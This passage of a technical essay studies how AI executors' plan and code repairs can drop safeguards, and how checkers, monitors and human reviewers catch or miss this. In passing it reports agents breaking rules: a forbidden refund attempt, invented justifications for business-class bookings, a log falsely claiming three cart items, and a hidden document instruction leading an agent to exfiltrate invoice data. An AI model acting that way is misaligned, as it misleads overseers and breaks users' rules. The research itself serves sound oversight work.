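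When the tools used the instructor's tests, each found a patch for almost 60% of the programs. The median patch from either tool passed 75% of the held-out tests. More thorough tests during repair led to better patches. But if a program already passed most of its tests, the tools were more likely to break behaviour that the held-out tests checked than to fix it. *Automated Patch Assessment for Program Repair at Scale* (2019) cites a later study of C programs, some of them from the same assignments, in which 73–81% of patches overfit.

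One student's program for finding the median of three numbers failed when the first number was the largest and the third was the median. Using the six generated tests, GenProg added a rule that returns the third number whenever the second is smaller than the first. Only one of those tests had a second number smaller than the first. Its numbers were 2, 0 and 1, so the third was the right answer. Given 6, 2 and 8, the patched program returns 8, although the original had correctly returned 6. The patched program passed all the generated tests. On the instructor's tests, it passed one that the original had failed, but failed two that the original had passed.

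Smith and colleagues also tested directly whether smaller patches overfit less. After GenProg finds a patch, it normally removes any edits that aren't needed to pass the tests. The researchers compared patches before and after this step and found no significant difference in how many held-out tests they passed. RSRepair makes only one edit per patch, yet its median patch did no better than GenProg's.

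These results seem to contradict those for DirectFix because the tools use size differently. DirectFix compares many possible repairs and chooses the simplest, which may work completely differently from the first one it could have found. GenProg finds a patch and then trims it. If the patch passes the tests for a bad reason, the trimmed version usually passes for the same reason. Similarly, an executor that finds a bad repair and then removes its unnecessary changes will probably still have a bad repair.

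The students' corrections also overfit. Their results on the held-out tests did not differ significantly from those of the tools' patches, even though the students could read the requirements.

### Patches by language models

The early tools had little information apart from the program and its tests. Qi and colleagues concluded that correct patches would require other information, and pointed to Prophet, a tool that had learned the common features of good patches from programmers' past work. Prophet correctly fixed 14 bugs in the same set where GenProg had correctly fixed two. Language models have much more information of this kind, because they learn from large amounts of human code and can read a description of the problem.

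SWE-bench is a widely used benchmark for such models, built from problems that people reported in open-source software. Epoch AI explains that the model receives the report and the code as it was before the fix, and writes a patch. The benchmark then runs two sets of tests. The first set fails on the old code and should pass after the repair. The second set tests some of the existing behaviour, so it passes on the old code and should still pass after the repair.

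These tests still miss errors. *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (2025) found that the benchmark had left out test files that the developers' fix didn't change. When the researchers ran all the available tests on patches from three AI systems, an average of 7.8% of the patches that had passed turned out to be wrong, as *Dissecting the SWE-Bench Leaderboards* (2025) reports. They also generated new tests to compare each passing patch with the developers' fix, and 29.6% of the patches behaved differently. A difference isn't always an error, because the problem report may allow more than one behaviour. *What's in a Benchmark?* (2026) cites a manual check of 251 patches written by an agent running on GPT-4, in which 12.75% had passed the tests but were wrong.

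These error rates are far lower than those of the 2015 tools. But maintainers can still reject a patch that behaves correctly. For METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), four maintainers of three open-source projects reviewed 296 patches by AI agents without knowing whether a person or a model had written them. They would have rejected about half of the AI patches that passed the tests, even after an adjustment for inconsistency in their judgments. The adjustment was needed because they accepted only 68% of a sample of human patches that the projects had adopted.

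Some rejected patches didn't solve the problem, or broke other code. Others worked but were verbose or ignored the project's conventions. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025, and later models may do better. The agents also had no chance to revise their work after a review, as a human contributor normally would. METR therefore doesn't treat the result as a limit on what agents can do. The result does show that the tests left out much of what maintainers cared about.

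METR's main analysis doesn't relate the maintainers' decisions to patch size. The human fixes in its sample changed only about 17 lines on average, so agents often produced unacceptable patches even for problems that had small solutions. The direct comparisons of size by Mechtaev and Smith used small programs and tools that had little information beyond the tests, so they are weak evidence about whether a current agent's smaller patches are safer than its larger ones.

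Tests can also be too strict. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise* points out that developers often write tests to validate one specific change, and that such tests may reject other correct solutions. Protecting the tape steps in the server move has the same effect on R2.

### From programs to plans

The results on deletion apply most directly to plans, because a backup can be as easy to remove from a plan as a security check is from a program. DirectFix suggests that closeness to the original is still useful for choosing among repairs that meet the written requirements. But closeness can't make up for a missing requirement when the correct repair is larger than the wrong one.

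A bad repair is easier to catch in a program than in a plan, because a programmer can run a patch thousands of times before anyone uses it and discard it if it fails. The executor erases server A only once, and although it can simulate the repaired plan first, a simulation in which server B never fails will not reveal the danger in R1.

However, a stated requirement is easier to check for a plan than for a program. A program may receive inputs that no test includes, while the server plan is a single sequence of six steps from a known starting state. If the model is accurate, a reviewer can check whether two copies exist after each step.

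An approver can also use held-out tests before the plan runs. The engineer could have simulated the failure of each step in turn, let the executor propose a repair, and checked each repair against requirements she had not given it. Simulating a tape drive failure would have produced R1, and she could have added the missing constraint before approving the plan.

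## Rechecking only the changed part of a plan

Once an approver has written down a requirement, software can check every repair against it. If a repair leaves most of the plan unchanged, the software should be able to reuse most of the earlier check. Talamadupula and colleagues gave this as one reason to keep a new plan similar to the old one. How much of the check can be reused depends on how far the effects of a change spread, which can be well beyond the changed steps.

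### Simulating a plan

A plan validator is a program that simulates a plan and reports whether it works. Howey, Long and Fox (2004) built one, called VAL, for an international planning competition, where it checked several thousand plans. VAL goes through the actions in time order, confirming that each action's preconditions hold before applying its effects. It also checks that simultaneous actions don't interfere with each other, and that any condition an action needs for its whole duration holds throughout. Finally, it checks that the plan reaches the goal. If the plan fails, VAL suggests how to fix it.

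R1, the server repair without a second copy, would pass this check. To reject it, a checker also needs the engineer's rule about copies.

### From formulas to automata

Linear temporal logic, or LTL, is a common language for such rules. Amir Pnueli proposed it in 1977 for checking computer programs. An LTL formula is true or false of a whole sequence of states. G means "always" and F means "eventually". The formula p W q, read "p weak until q", means that p holds until q becomes true, or forever if q never does. Three rules for the server move are:

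- G(erased → two_copies): whenever A is erased, at least two checked copies exist.
- ¬erased W spare_checked: nobody erases A until there is a checked copy somewhere other than A and B.
- F(service_on_B): the service eventually runs on B.

The first two are safety properties, so a plan that violates one does so at a specific step. A plan violates the third only by ending without moving the service.

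A program can translate each formula into an automaton, a simple machine that is always in one of a few states and may change state after each step of the plan. Each state represents what the rest of the plan still has to satisfy. The automaton for the spare-copy rule starts in "waiting". It moves to "met" once a checked spare exists, or to "broken" if the executor erases A first. The approved plan takes the three automata through these states:

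| After step | Two copies at erasure | Spare before erasure | Service on B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Back up A to tape | Unbroken | Waiting | Open |
| 2. Check the tape | Unbroken | Met | Open |
| 3. Copy A to B | Unbroken | Met | Open |
| 4. Check B | Unbroken | Met | Open |
| 5. Switch the service to B | Unbroken | Met | Met |
| 6. Erase A | Unbroken | Met | Met |

An automaton's state can record something the current facts don't show. For example, the spare-copy automaton stays in "met" even if someone later overwrites the tape.

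### Starting at the first change

While checking the approved plan, the checker can store two things after each step i: the world state sᵢ, which is the set of facts true at that point, and the combined state qᵢ of the automata. After a repair, it loads the pair stored just before the first change and simulates the altered steps from there. Suppose it reaches a world state s′ and an automaton state q′, with only the approved steps j+1 to n still to come. If

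s′ = sⱼ and q′ = qⱼ

then the rest of the plan will pass through exactly the same states as before, so the old verdict still applies. If the pairs differ, the checker simulates the next step and compares again. If they never match, it has to check the whole remainder.

R2 replaces the tape steps with disk steps and then continues with steps 3 to 6. After the second step, the automata match because a checked spare exists in both plans, but the world states differ.

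| Fact after the second step | Approved plan | R2 |
|---|---|---|
| A holds data | Yes | Yes |
| The tape drive works | Yes | No |
| A checked tape exists | Yes | No |
| A checked disk exists | No | Yes |
| A checked spare copy exists | Yes | Yes |

Steps 3 to 6 don't change any facts about the tape or the disk, so the full world states never match and the checker has to go through all six steps of R2. It can stop after the second step only if it ignores the tape drive and treats "checked tape" and "checked disk" as the same fact, "checked spare copy", because the states then match.

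This abstraction is safe if the ignored differences don't affect any remaining step or rule. The checker can work backwards through steps 3 to 6 and list the facts that these steps and the rules depend on. The steps need data on A, but none needs the tape drive, and the rules count tape and disk copies alike. If the company also required a copy in another building, and only tapes went there, the checker would have to distinguish tape from disk.

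### Why a small edit can need a long recheck

R1 only drops the two tape steps, but its states never match those of the approved plan because it has no spare copy. The checker therefore has to continue to the last step, where R1 breaks the two-copies rule. Checking only the steps next to the edit would have missed this. *Work Agents* (2026), a survey of AI agents that do office and technical work, recommends a local recheck for a local defect and a check of any later results that depend on a changed prerequisite.

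Storing results for segments of a plan can shorten the recheck even when the states never match. *Dynamic Membership for Regular Languages* (Amarilli, Jachiet and Paperman, 2021) describes a standard way to do this for an automaton that reads a long sequence. The sequence is divided into halves, quarters and so on, down to single steps. Each segment has a stored table that lists, for every state the automaton could start in, the state it will end in.

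Steps 1 to 3 take the spare-copy rule from "waiting" to "met". Steps 4 to 6 include the erasure, so they leave the rule at "met" if it was already met but take it from "waiting" to "broken". If the executor drops the tape check, steps 1 to 3 leave the rule at "waiting". The program combines this with the stored result for steps 4 to 6 and gets "broken" without going through those steps again. When one step is replaced in a plan of 1,024 steps, the program updates ten combined tables instead of rereading the whole plan.

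Amarilli and colleagues allow only replacements, because insertions and deletions make the sequence itself harder to maintain. A step can still be deleted by replacing it with an empty one. The tables stay small only if the rules depend on few facts, since 50 true-or-false facts allow more than a quadrillion world states.

Timing makes matches rarer. If the disk backup takes two hours longer than the tape backup, every later step starts two hours late. The switch might then miss a 6 a.m. deadline, even though the repair didn't change that step. Quantities that change continuously, such as a battery's charge, are even harder to check. One of Howey and colleagues' examples requires t⁴ − 3t + 1 to stay above 0 while t goes from 0 to 3. The value is 1 at the start and 73 at the end, but −1 when t is 1, so the checker has to find every point where the value crosses zero. VAL restricts the formulas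 it accepts so that it can do this reliably.

Shared resources can spread the effects of an edit to other agents' plans. Gordon (2011), in *Asimovian Adaptive Agents*, describes two rovers and a lander on another planet. One rover collects samples and the other carries them to the lander, which sends data to Earth. The carrier must never deliver while the lander is transmitting. Suppose an edit keeps the lander transmitting when it used to switch to receiving. The carrier can now arrive during a transmission, even though neither rover's plan has changed. To find such conflicts, the checker has to consider combinations of the agents' states. This example has only 12 combinations, but ten agents with three states each have 59,049.

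Uncertain outcomes also add cases to check, since ten steps with two possible outcomes each can produce up to 1,024 histories. To reuse its earlier result, the checker must match every state that could follow the edited steps to one it has already checked.

### Edits that need no recheck

Some edits can't break a rule that a plan already satisfies. Each agent in Gordon's example has a plan that permits many sequences of actions. Model checking verifies such a plan by searching every state the plan can reach. If the lander's transmitter breaks, the lander can delete the transmit action from its plan. Every remaining sequence was already permitted by the original plan, which passed the check, so the lander doesn't need to recheck the edited plan.

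The server example is different because the approved plan is a single sequence, so deleting two steps to produce R1 created a new sequence that nobody had checked. Deleting an option from Gordon's plans only removes some of the old sequences. The engineer could take advantage of this by approving a plan that permits either a tape or a disk backup. If the tape drive failed, the executor would drop the tape option and follow a sequence that had already passed.

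Adding an option is riskier because it can let an agent reach states it couldn't reach before. Gordon's algorithms restart the search at the changed part of the plan, and one of them was up to half a billion times as fast as a full check. Some reject harmless edits. Their guarantee covers rules such as "never p" and "every p leads to q", but not rules about what must happen earlier, such as "every q comes after a p". In a fixed sequence, the stored automaton state handles these rules because it records whether p has happened.

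### Reusing proofs

Hardware and software developers also use incremental checking, since they may change a design many times a day. According to *A Syntactic-Semantic Approach to Incremental Verification* (2013), some model checkers keep the states they explored for the previous version of a program and search again only where the new version differs. *Syntax-driven Incremental Program Verification of Matching Logic Properties* (2026) arranges the parts of a program in a tree, much like the segments of a plan. When a programmer corrects one condition in a sorting program, the checker reanalyses only the changed branch and the path from it to the root and keeps its results for the other branches.

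*Learning to Formulate* (2026) applies the idea to AI agents that design computing systems in stages and prove each stage correct. The checker records which constraints each proof uses. After a change, it rechecks the affected proofs and everything that depends on them. In a five-stage design for matrix multiplication, this cut the number of solver queries from 92 to 27 and made checking 2.51 times as fast.

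The old proofs remain valid only if the record of dependencies is complete. Without the rule about copies, for example, an incremental checker would let the tape check be deleted from the server move without rechecking the erasure.

### Patching a robot's controller

A robot that works among moving people and objects needs a response to each thing they might do, so a fixed sequence of steps isn't enough. A program can compute a controller, which is a network of these responses, from a specification in temporal logic. The specification requires the robot to meet its goals, such as visiting several rooms repeatedly without a collision, if its surroundings behave as assumed. Computing the whole controller is slow, so Livingston, Murray and Burdick (2012), in *Backtracking temporal logic synthesis for uncertain environments*, proposed repairing only the part that a change affects.

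Livingston developed this method in a doctoral thesis, *Incremental Control Synthesis for Robotics in the Presence of Temporal Logic Specifications* (2016). Each point in the controller has two labels. One names the goal the robot is heading for, and the other is a number that falls as the robot makes progress towards it. When a new obstacle blocks the way, the repair program works as follows:

1. It selects an area around the obstacle.
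2. It lists the states in which the robot can enter the area. It also lists possible exits, which must have lower numbers than every entry and every blocked point.
3. It computes a local controller that takes the robot from any entry to some exit, whatever the surroundings do within the assumptions.
4. It replaces the old part of the controller with the new one.

For example, if the robot enters the area at a point numbered 9 and the blocked point is numbered 7, it has to leave at a point numbered 6 or lower. The robot always leaves the area closer to its goal than it entered, so the patch can't make it loop forever. Livingston proves that the patched controller meets the specification for the changed surroundings. Some changes need no patch, such as the surroundings losing an option or the robot gaining one.

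Livingston tested patching on random 32-by-32 grids with five goals and two moving obstacles. Each test blocked one more cell on a route the robot might take. The program tried patching areas that reached from one to five cells around the blocked cell, and stopped when a patch worked. Sometimes none did, in which case the program has to recompute the whole controller. In related experiments in *Hot-swapping robot task goals in reactive formal synthesis*, Livingston and Murray added new places for a robot to visit, and patching compared favourably with recomputing.

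The proof gives an approver a kind of assurance that a distance budget doesn't. It holds for a patch of any size because it relies on the specification and the numbers rather than similarity to the old controller. But the patch can take the robot along any route the specification allows, including one past a room the approver wanted it to avoid but never mentioned.

### Checking the plans and actions of language models

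Incremental checking is easiest when an AI agent chooses its actions one at a time, because each new action only extends the sequence and the checker can start from its stored state. *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (Kamath, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes Agent-C, a system that checks each tool call before it runs. A tool call is an agent's request to another program, for instance to look up an order. Under one rule, the agent may open an order only if it has already identified the customer and the order belongs to that customer. If a call would break a rule, Agent-C blocks it and makes the language model generate another.

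Kamath and colleagues tested Agent-C on simulated customer service for a shop and an airline.

| | Conformance to the rules, without → with Agent-C | Tasks completed within the rules, without → with Agent-C |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 77.4% → 100% | 71.8% → 75.2% |
| GPT-5 | 83.7% → 100% | 66.1% → 70.6% |

Agent-C blocks every call that breaks a written rule, so full conformance is expected. The agents also completed more tasks, which is a more informative result. In one test, a customer demanded a refund to a PayPal account instead of the credit card used for the purchase. Claude Sonnet 4.5 tried to comply, although its instructions forbade it. With Agent-C, it refused and passed the case to a person. Newer models have since replaced both of those tested and may need fewer corrections.

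An action can break no rule and still make it impossible to finish the task within the rules. Suppose the tape drive has failed and the executor uses the last free disk for something else. It can then no longer make a second checked copy, so it can never erase A. *MENTOR* (Anand, Chatzi and colleagues, 2026) treats the task as a game between the agent and its environment, and works out in advance which calls would make a violation unavoidable and which would bring the agent closer to finishing. It blocks the first kind and suggests the second, because an agent whose calls are only blocked may keep trying forbidden ones.

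In one example, a company's travel manual says that employees must check the distance before booking and must not fly on trips shorter than 500 km. Without MENTOR, agents often invented an urgent reason to book business class, or never booked anything. In tests on eight kinds of task, small open-weight models with MENTOR followed the manuals better than proprietary models without it.

Other systems check a complete plan before it runs. In *VeriPlan* (2025), a user confirms a set of rules and decides how strict each one is. A model checker then lists the rules that the language model's plan breaks, and the language model writes a new plan. If the new plan has little in common with the old one, few of the earlier check results can be reused, which is another reason to ask for a repair instead of a new plan.

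A language model can also write the rules. *Bridging LLM Planning Agents and Formal Methods* (2025) uses one to translate both the plan and its requirements into a form that a model checker accepts. If the model gets the task wrong, the same mistake could appear in both translations. *As You Wish* (2026), which plans missions for farm robots, reduces this risk by having a separate model write the formulas without being shown how the first one made the plan.

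*Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey, cites a 12-participant study in which model checking improved people's plans and their satisfaction with them. It also warns that exhaustive checks become impractical as plans get longer and involve more facts. Asking a language model to judge the plan is easier, and at best one such method found 90% of the flaws with no false alarms (90% recall and 100% precision). But the model's judgment isn't guaranteed to be correct, and a model that writes an unsafe plan may also defend it when asked to criticize it.

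### Missing rules and wrong models

A recheck covers only the properties that someone has turned into rules. MENTOR's language models translate a manual into formulas, test them on example runs and revise them when the results disagree. Anand and colleagues acknowledge that passing these tests doesn't prove the formulas include every requirement. They also found that the automatic grader of an existing benchmark accepted some incorrect runs because it didn't check the details of the tool calls. Some requirements may never become formulas. Howey and colleagues mention goals that no planning language can express, such as political or secret ones.

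The model of the world can also be wrong. Livingston's grid tests assumed that each moving obstacle would keep returning to the middle of its own small area. If one stops in a doorway for good, the proof no longer guarantees what the robot will achieve. *INPROVF* (2025) repairs robot controllers after such assumptions fail. *Patching Control Lyapunov Barrier Functions for Temporal Logic Specifications with Bounded Controls* (2026) limits its guarantee to the idealized model of the robot and to starting points inside a certified region.

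R2 could fail in the same way. Suppose the backup disk is inside server B. After the executor erases A, the disk and B each hold a checked copy, so the recheck passes, but a single fire could destroy both.

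## Whether overseers recognize a repair as faithful

When software can't settle whether a repair is acceptable, the approver or another overseer has to judge it by looking at it. A repair can look strange to that person even though it is faithful, meaning that it keeps every approved property, or look ordinary even though it isn't.

### Explicable, legible and predictable plans

Researchers who study how people make sense of robots distinguish three qualities of a plan (Chakraborti, Kulkarni and colleagues, *Explicability?*, 2018). An explicable plan is close to what an observer who knows the goal expects. A predictable plan lets the observer work out the remaining steps from the steps so far. A legible plan reveals its goal early to an observer who doesn't know it.

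A plan can have one of these qualities without the others. If two routes to a destination are equally short, an observer would find either one reasonable but can't foresee which the robot will take. Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa (2013), in *Legibility and Predictability of Robot Motion*, showed that matching expectations can also conflict with revealing the goal. (They call motion that matches expectations "predictable", which is closer to "explicable" as defined above.) Suppose a robot hand is reaching for one of two objects close together. People expect it to go straight to its target, but a straight path leaves the target unclear for much of the way. Swinging out to one side makes the target obvious sooner but looks odd.

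In *Integrating human observer inferences into robot motion planning*, Dragan and Srinivasa (2014) showed 432 people videos of a dot, a robot called HERB or a human arm moving toward a target along a straight or exaggerated path. Some participants drew the path they expected and then rated how well the video matched it. Others stopped the video as soon as they thought they knew the target. The straight path matched expectations better, by 0.8 points on a seven-point scale, and the exaggerated path revealed the target sooner. Both effects were small, and for HERB the straight path matched expectations no better than the exaggerated one. When they asked five more people what they expected HERB to do, each imagined a different path for a different reason. One thought its hand was big enough to knock over the other object, and another thought it would move one joint at a time.

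In the server move, the engineer knows the goal, so predictability matters more than legibility. R1 starts by copying A to B. If she has heard that the tape drive failed, she can't tell from this step whether the executor has dropped the backup or will make one on a disk later. She finds out for certain only when the executor erases A. R2 makes the disk backup first, so she can see from the start that there will be a second copy.

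### The expected plan and the approved plan

Zhang, Sreedharan and colleagues (2015), in *Plan Explicability and Predictability for Robot Task Planning*, have a robot choose the plan π that minimizes

cost(π) + α × dist(π, π_E)

where π_E is the plan the observer expects and α is the weight on matching it. If the observer would accept several plans, one can measure the distance to the closest of them, as *A Bayesian Account of Measures of Interpretability in Human-AI Interaction* (2020) does. A distance budget instead measures how far a repair is from the approved plan, which may no longer be what anyone expects.

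R1 is always closer to the approved plan than R2 by action count, but how far each is from the expected plan depends on what the observer knows.

| What the observer expects after the failure | Distance of R1 | Distance of R2 |
|---|---|---|
| The approved plan, because she hasn't heard about the tape drive | 2 | 4 |
| A disk backup, because she wants two checked copies | 2 | 0 |
| The shortest plan that reaches the goal | 0 | 2 |

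If the engineer knows about the failure and remembers why she wanted the tape, she will expect R2. A colleague who knows only the goal would find R1 more natural. An explicable repair therefore protects the second copy only if the observer already has that copy in mind.

Since the plan a person expects can't be observed directly, Zhang and colleagues estimate the distance to it indirectly. People watch a plan and label each action with the task it seems to serve, or leave it blank if it makes no sense. The plan's explicability is the share of actions with a label. A program learns from these labels and then searches for plans that people can understand.

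In a test with a real robot, the program planned how to build towers of blocks. Some blocks were heavy but looked the same as the light ones, so the optimal plan could include extra moves that seemed pointless. Thirteen people watched videos of both kinds of plan for eight problems, chosen because the optimal plan was likely to look odd. They could make sense of 97.3% of the actions in the program's plans and 77.8% of those in the optimal plans. For ease of understanding, they rated the program's plans 9.65 out of 10 and the optimal plans 6.92.

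This score can't detect a missing precaution, because people can leave blanks only beside steps that are in the plan. R1 omits the backup, but it would still score 100% because every remaining step serves an obvious task. Chakraborti, Kulkarni and colleagues make a related objection that people may be able to say what an action is for without having expected it.

### Explaining the new plan

An executor can also keep a surprising plan and explain it. Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues (2017), in *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation*, treat an explanation as a set of corrections to the observer's model of the task. Let M_H be the observer's model and M̂ the same model after the corrections. The smallest complete explanation of a plan π is the one that achieves

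minimize |M̂ Δ M_H| such that C(π, M̂) = C*(M̂)

Here |M̂ Δ M_H| is the number of corrections, C(π, M̂) is the cost of the plan in the corrected model, and C*(M̂) is the lowest cost of any plan in that model. The observer therefore learns just enough to see that no other plan would be better. Each correction must agree with the planner's own model.

Chakraborti and colleagues give the example of a robot called Fetch, which has to tuck in its arm and crouch before it moves. Tucking in the arm also makes it crouch. An observer who knows none of this sees the tucking as a wasted step. Telling the observer that moving requires a tucked arm is enough to explain the step. But if the observer later learns that moving also requires crouching, and still doesn't know that tucking makes the robot crouch, the plan will seem to lack a step. They therefore also define a longer explanation, which stays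 valid whatever else the observer learns about the planner's model.

Suppose the engineer has added her rule about two checked copies to the task, so that R2 is the shortest working plan. To see why R2 is reasonable, she has to learn that the tape drive has failed and, if she doesn't already know, that a disk with enough space is available. But if the disk is inside server B and she assumes it's somewhere else, the smallest explanation won't correct her, because R2 already looks best to her. An approver deciding whether to accept a repair also needs to know the facts that count against it.

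If the planner's model doesn't include her rule, R1 is the shortest plan. To justify it, the executor would have to tell her that erasing A doesn't require a second copy. She would probably object. Chakraborti and colleagues allow for an observer who disputes an explanation and corrects the planner instead, but their method assumes the planner knows the observer's model. A planner unaware of her rule would report only that the tape drive had failed, which is true and might persuade her to accept R1.

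In a second paper called *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation*, Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues (2018) tested these explanations with a simulated rescue robot whose map was more up to date than its commander's. First, 22 participants played the robot and explained its routes by marking corrections on the commander's map. Most explanations listed every difference between the maps, but when the researchers asked for as little information as possible, most were the smallest complete explanation.

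Another 27 people played the commander and judged whether each route was the best one. They could ask for an explanation for a small points penalty, and most of those who asked judged the route correctly. Participants also asked for one about a third of the time when the route was already the best on their own map, so matching expectations didn't remove the need for explanations. It also led to worse routes. Those that needed no explanation had an average cost of 16, compared with 5.5 for the robot's best routes, which needed an average of 2.5 corrections. All the routes were passable, so the experiment doesn't show whether explanations help people catch a plan that would fail.

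### Whether stable plans are easier to follow

Fox and colleagues gave the load on human observers as one reason to keep a new plan close to the old one. This is plausible, since someone who already knows most of the steps has less to learn, but it is supported by argument rather than a test. Talamadupula and colleagues class this benefit as intangible, unlike measurable ones such as planning time, and their warehouse experiments didn't involve human observers.

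Zhang and colleagues' robot study used human observers, but it compared plans by how well the observers could make sense of them, and the observers hadn't approved an earlier plan. A direct test would have people approve a plan and then show them repairs at different distances from the original. It would have to measure people's errors as well as their effort, because a repair that takes little effort to accept may also be easy to accept by mistake.

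### Trust in plausible plans

*Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) studied how well people judge an AI agent's plans. 248 people used an agent running on GPT-3.5 for six simulated everyday tasks. Three of the initial plans were sound and three were flawed. Some participants could edit the plans, some could supervise each step, some could do both and some neither. All participants said whether they trusted each plan to produce the right result.

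The table shows the results for the 63 people who could neither edit nor supervise.

| Task | Initial plan | Trusted the plan | Agent got the right result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exchange currency twice | Flawed | 89% | 0% |
| Pay a credit card bill | Flawed | 79% | 78% |
| Book a television repair | Flawed | 90% | 44% |
| Change an alarm | Sound | 94% | 95% |
| Book flights | Sound | 87% | 98% |
| Plan a trip to Japan | Sound | 81% | 6% |

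Trust was high for every plan and had little to do with the result. The currency plan put both transactions into one step, but the agent could take only one action per step, so it never made the second exchange. In the trip task, the plan was fine, but the agent usually chose an itinerary that didn't match the request. The credit card plan was labeled "flawed", but the agent usually got that task right anyway, so trust in the plan was less misplaced than the label suggests.

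Editing the plans didn't make people's trust more accurate. It improved the currency plan a little, but it made all three sound plans worse on average and increased mental effort and frustration. Supervision raised the success rate in the trip task from 6% to 23% among people who couldn't edit. Current agents make fewer mistakes than GPT-3.5 did, but that doesn't make people better at spotting the mistakes that remain.

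*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports similar problems when people reviewed what an agent had already done on the web. In one case, the agent wrote in its log that it had added three items to a shopping cart, and the participant believed it, although the cart held only two. People who accepted wrong answers often said that the agent had followed a reasonable process. R1 would also meet that standard, because its four steps are a reasonable way to move a service.

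The researchers then designed a display that listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Twelve people found errors faster with it, but their final judgments were not meaningfully more accurate. When they missed an error, they were more confident that the agent was right. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people who did programming tasks with an agent were also often highly confident while missing defects that caused no visible failure, partly because they ran only generic checks.

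### Small changes that get too little scrutiny

People decide how carefully to review something partly by its size. In Felder and colleagues' interviews, practitioners planned more carefully for large features, unfamiliar systems and sensitive components, and often sent small changes straight to an agent because planning would slow them down. This saves time if small changes are usually harmless. But R1 removes just two lines from the server plan, and those lines make the erasure safe.

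Frequent requests can also make approval a habit. One practitioner said that an agent's repeated requests for confirmation had trained them to press Enter instead of discussing the plan. Felder and colleagues also cite a long-term study in which people who repeatedly saw code changes by AI agents approved more of them and commented on fewer lines. None of this evidence compares small and large changes that carry the same risk, so it makes the danger plausible but doesn't show how large it is.

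*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) reports a more direct experiment on single steps that look harmless. In its example, a user allows an agent to send only summary totals to an auditor. A malicious instruction hidden in a document leads the agent to copy the full invoice data into a file, which it then asks to send to the auditor. The recipient is approved and the file name is ordinary, so nothing in the request shows that it breaks the user's rule.

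Eighty volunteers each made 12 decisions about requests like this, half of them unsafe. Each volunteer used one of four displays.

| Display | Unsafe requests approved | Safe requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| Exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| Details, the user's original rule and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
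| The same facts, organized around the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. Stating the consequence may have helped further. The adjusted result was 7.9 percentage points better than with the log, but the 95% interval ran from 19.7 points better to 3.8 points worse. When the violation depended on a chain of several steps, people approved 7 of 30 unsafe requests with each display. A repair that causes harm several steps after the edit could be just as hard to catch.

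### Showing what a change affects

Code review tools usually highlight the lines that changed. A display for plan repairs could instead highlight the properties that the change affects and give the reason for the change. The table shows what the engineer would see for each server repair.

| | R1 | R2 |
|---|---|---|
| Changed steps | 2 removed | 2 removed, 2 added |
| Reason | The tape drive has failed | The tape drive has failed |
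| Checked copies when A is erased | 1 instead of 2 | 2, as before |

Judging by the changed steps, R1 looks like the smaller repair, and the reason for both repairs is the same. The overseer can tell what is wrong with R1 only from the number of copies.

Even if nobody has told the executor to count copies, it could compare the two plans just before each irreversible step. When the executor is about to erase A, a checked tape exists in the approved plan, but R1 has neither that tape nor another backup in its place. Practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) also cared whether they could undo an agent's action, and the study recommends keeping permission boundaries in place when an agent changes its plan.

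Any such display depends on the software behind it. Hossain and colleagues' monitor detected 89.2% of 120 violations when they tested it separately. A reviewer who relies on its summary gets no warning of the violations it missed.

Felder and colleagues cite studies in which explanations made people more likely to accept an AI system's recommendation whether or not it was right, but showing sources could help them judge it. Their review tool therefore asks the agent to say whether it found evidence for each important assumption in the code, took the assumption from a named source, plans to test it later or has no support for it. Developers who used the tool devoted a larger share of their comments to how the software should behave and how to verify it. They also felt more in control, though their reviews took longer.

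One assumption in R2 is that the disk is separate from server B. If the executor had to mark this assumption as unsupported, the engineer would have a reason to find out where the disk is before allowing the erasure.

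## Keeping a learned policy close to an approved one

The executors discussed so far follow a plan that someone can read and compare with its repaired version. An executor trained by machine learning may have no such plan. It follows a policy, a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. For a language model, the situation is the text so far and the action is the next token, a word or part of a word. Further training can shift all these probabilities at once, so engineers can't count changed steps. They instead measure how far the new probabilities are from those of a reference policy, usually by Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence.

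### Comparing probabilities

Suppose a learned executor is moving the service from server A to server B, and the tape drive has failed.

| Response | Reference policy | New policy |
|---|---|---|
| Back up to a disk | 90% | 80% |
| Ask the engineer | 9% | 10% |
| Continue without a backup | 1% | 10% |

If π₀ is the reference policy and π the new one, the KL divergence of π from π₀ is

KL(π ‖ π₀) = Σ π(a) × ln(π(a) / π₀(a))

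where the sum runs over the possible actions a. It is 0 if the two policies are identical. Here it is about 0.15 nats, the unit that goes with natural logarithms. By far the largest term comes from continuing without a backup, which is now ten times as likely.

The divergence depends on the order of the policies. KL(π₀ ‖ π) is only 0.07 in this example, and the two orders can differ much more. If the new policy never asked the engineer and kept the other two responses in their old proportions, KL(π ‖ π₀) would be 0.09 but KL(π₀ ‖ π) would be infinite. Training from human feedback normally limits KL(π ‖ π₀), which rises sharply when the policy adds new behaviour but barely rises when it drops something it did only occasionally.

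### Trust regions

In reinforcement learning, a program tries actions, receives rewards and adjusts its policy to earn more. The data for each adjustment come from the old policy, so they say little about situations that only a very different policy would reach. Schulman, Levine and colleagues (2015), in *Trust Region Policy Optimization*, therefore kept each new policy π′ within a "trust region" around the old policy π. They proved that

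η(π′) ≥ L(π′) − C × max over s of KL(π(·|s) ‖ π′(·|s)), with C = 4εγ / (1 − γ)²

Here η is the policy's expected total reward, and each step of delay multiplies a reward by γ, a number below 1. L estimates the new policy's total reward from the situations s that the old policy visits. ε is the most by which any single action is better or worse than what the old policy would do on average. The new policy's actual total reward can therefore fall short of the estimate by at most C times the largest divergence in any situation.

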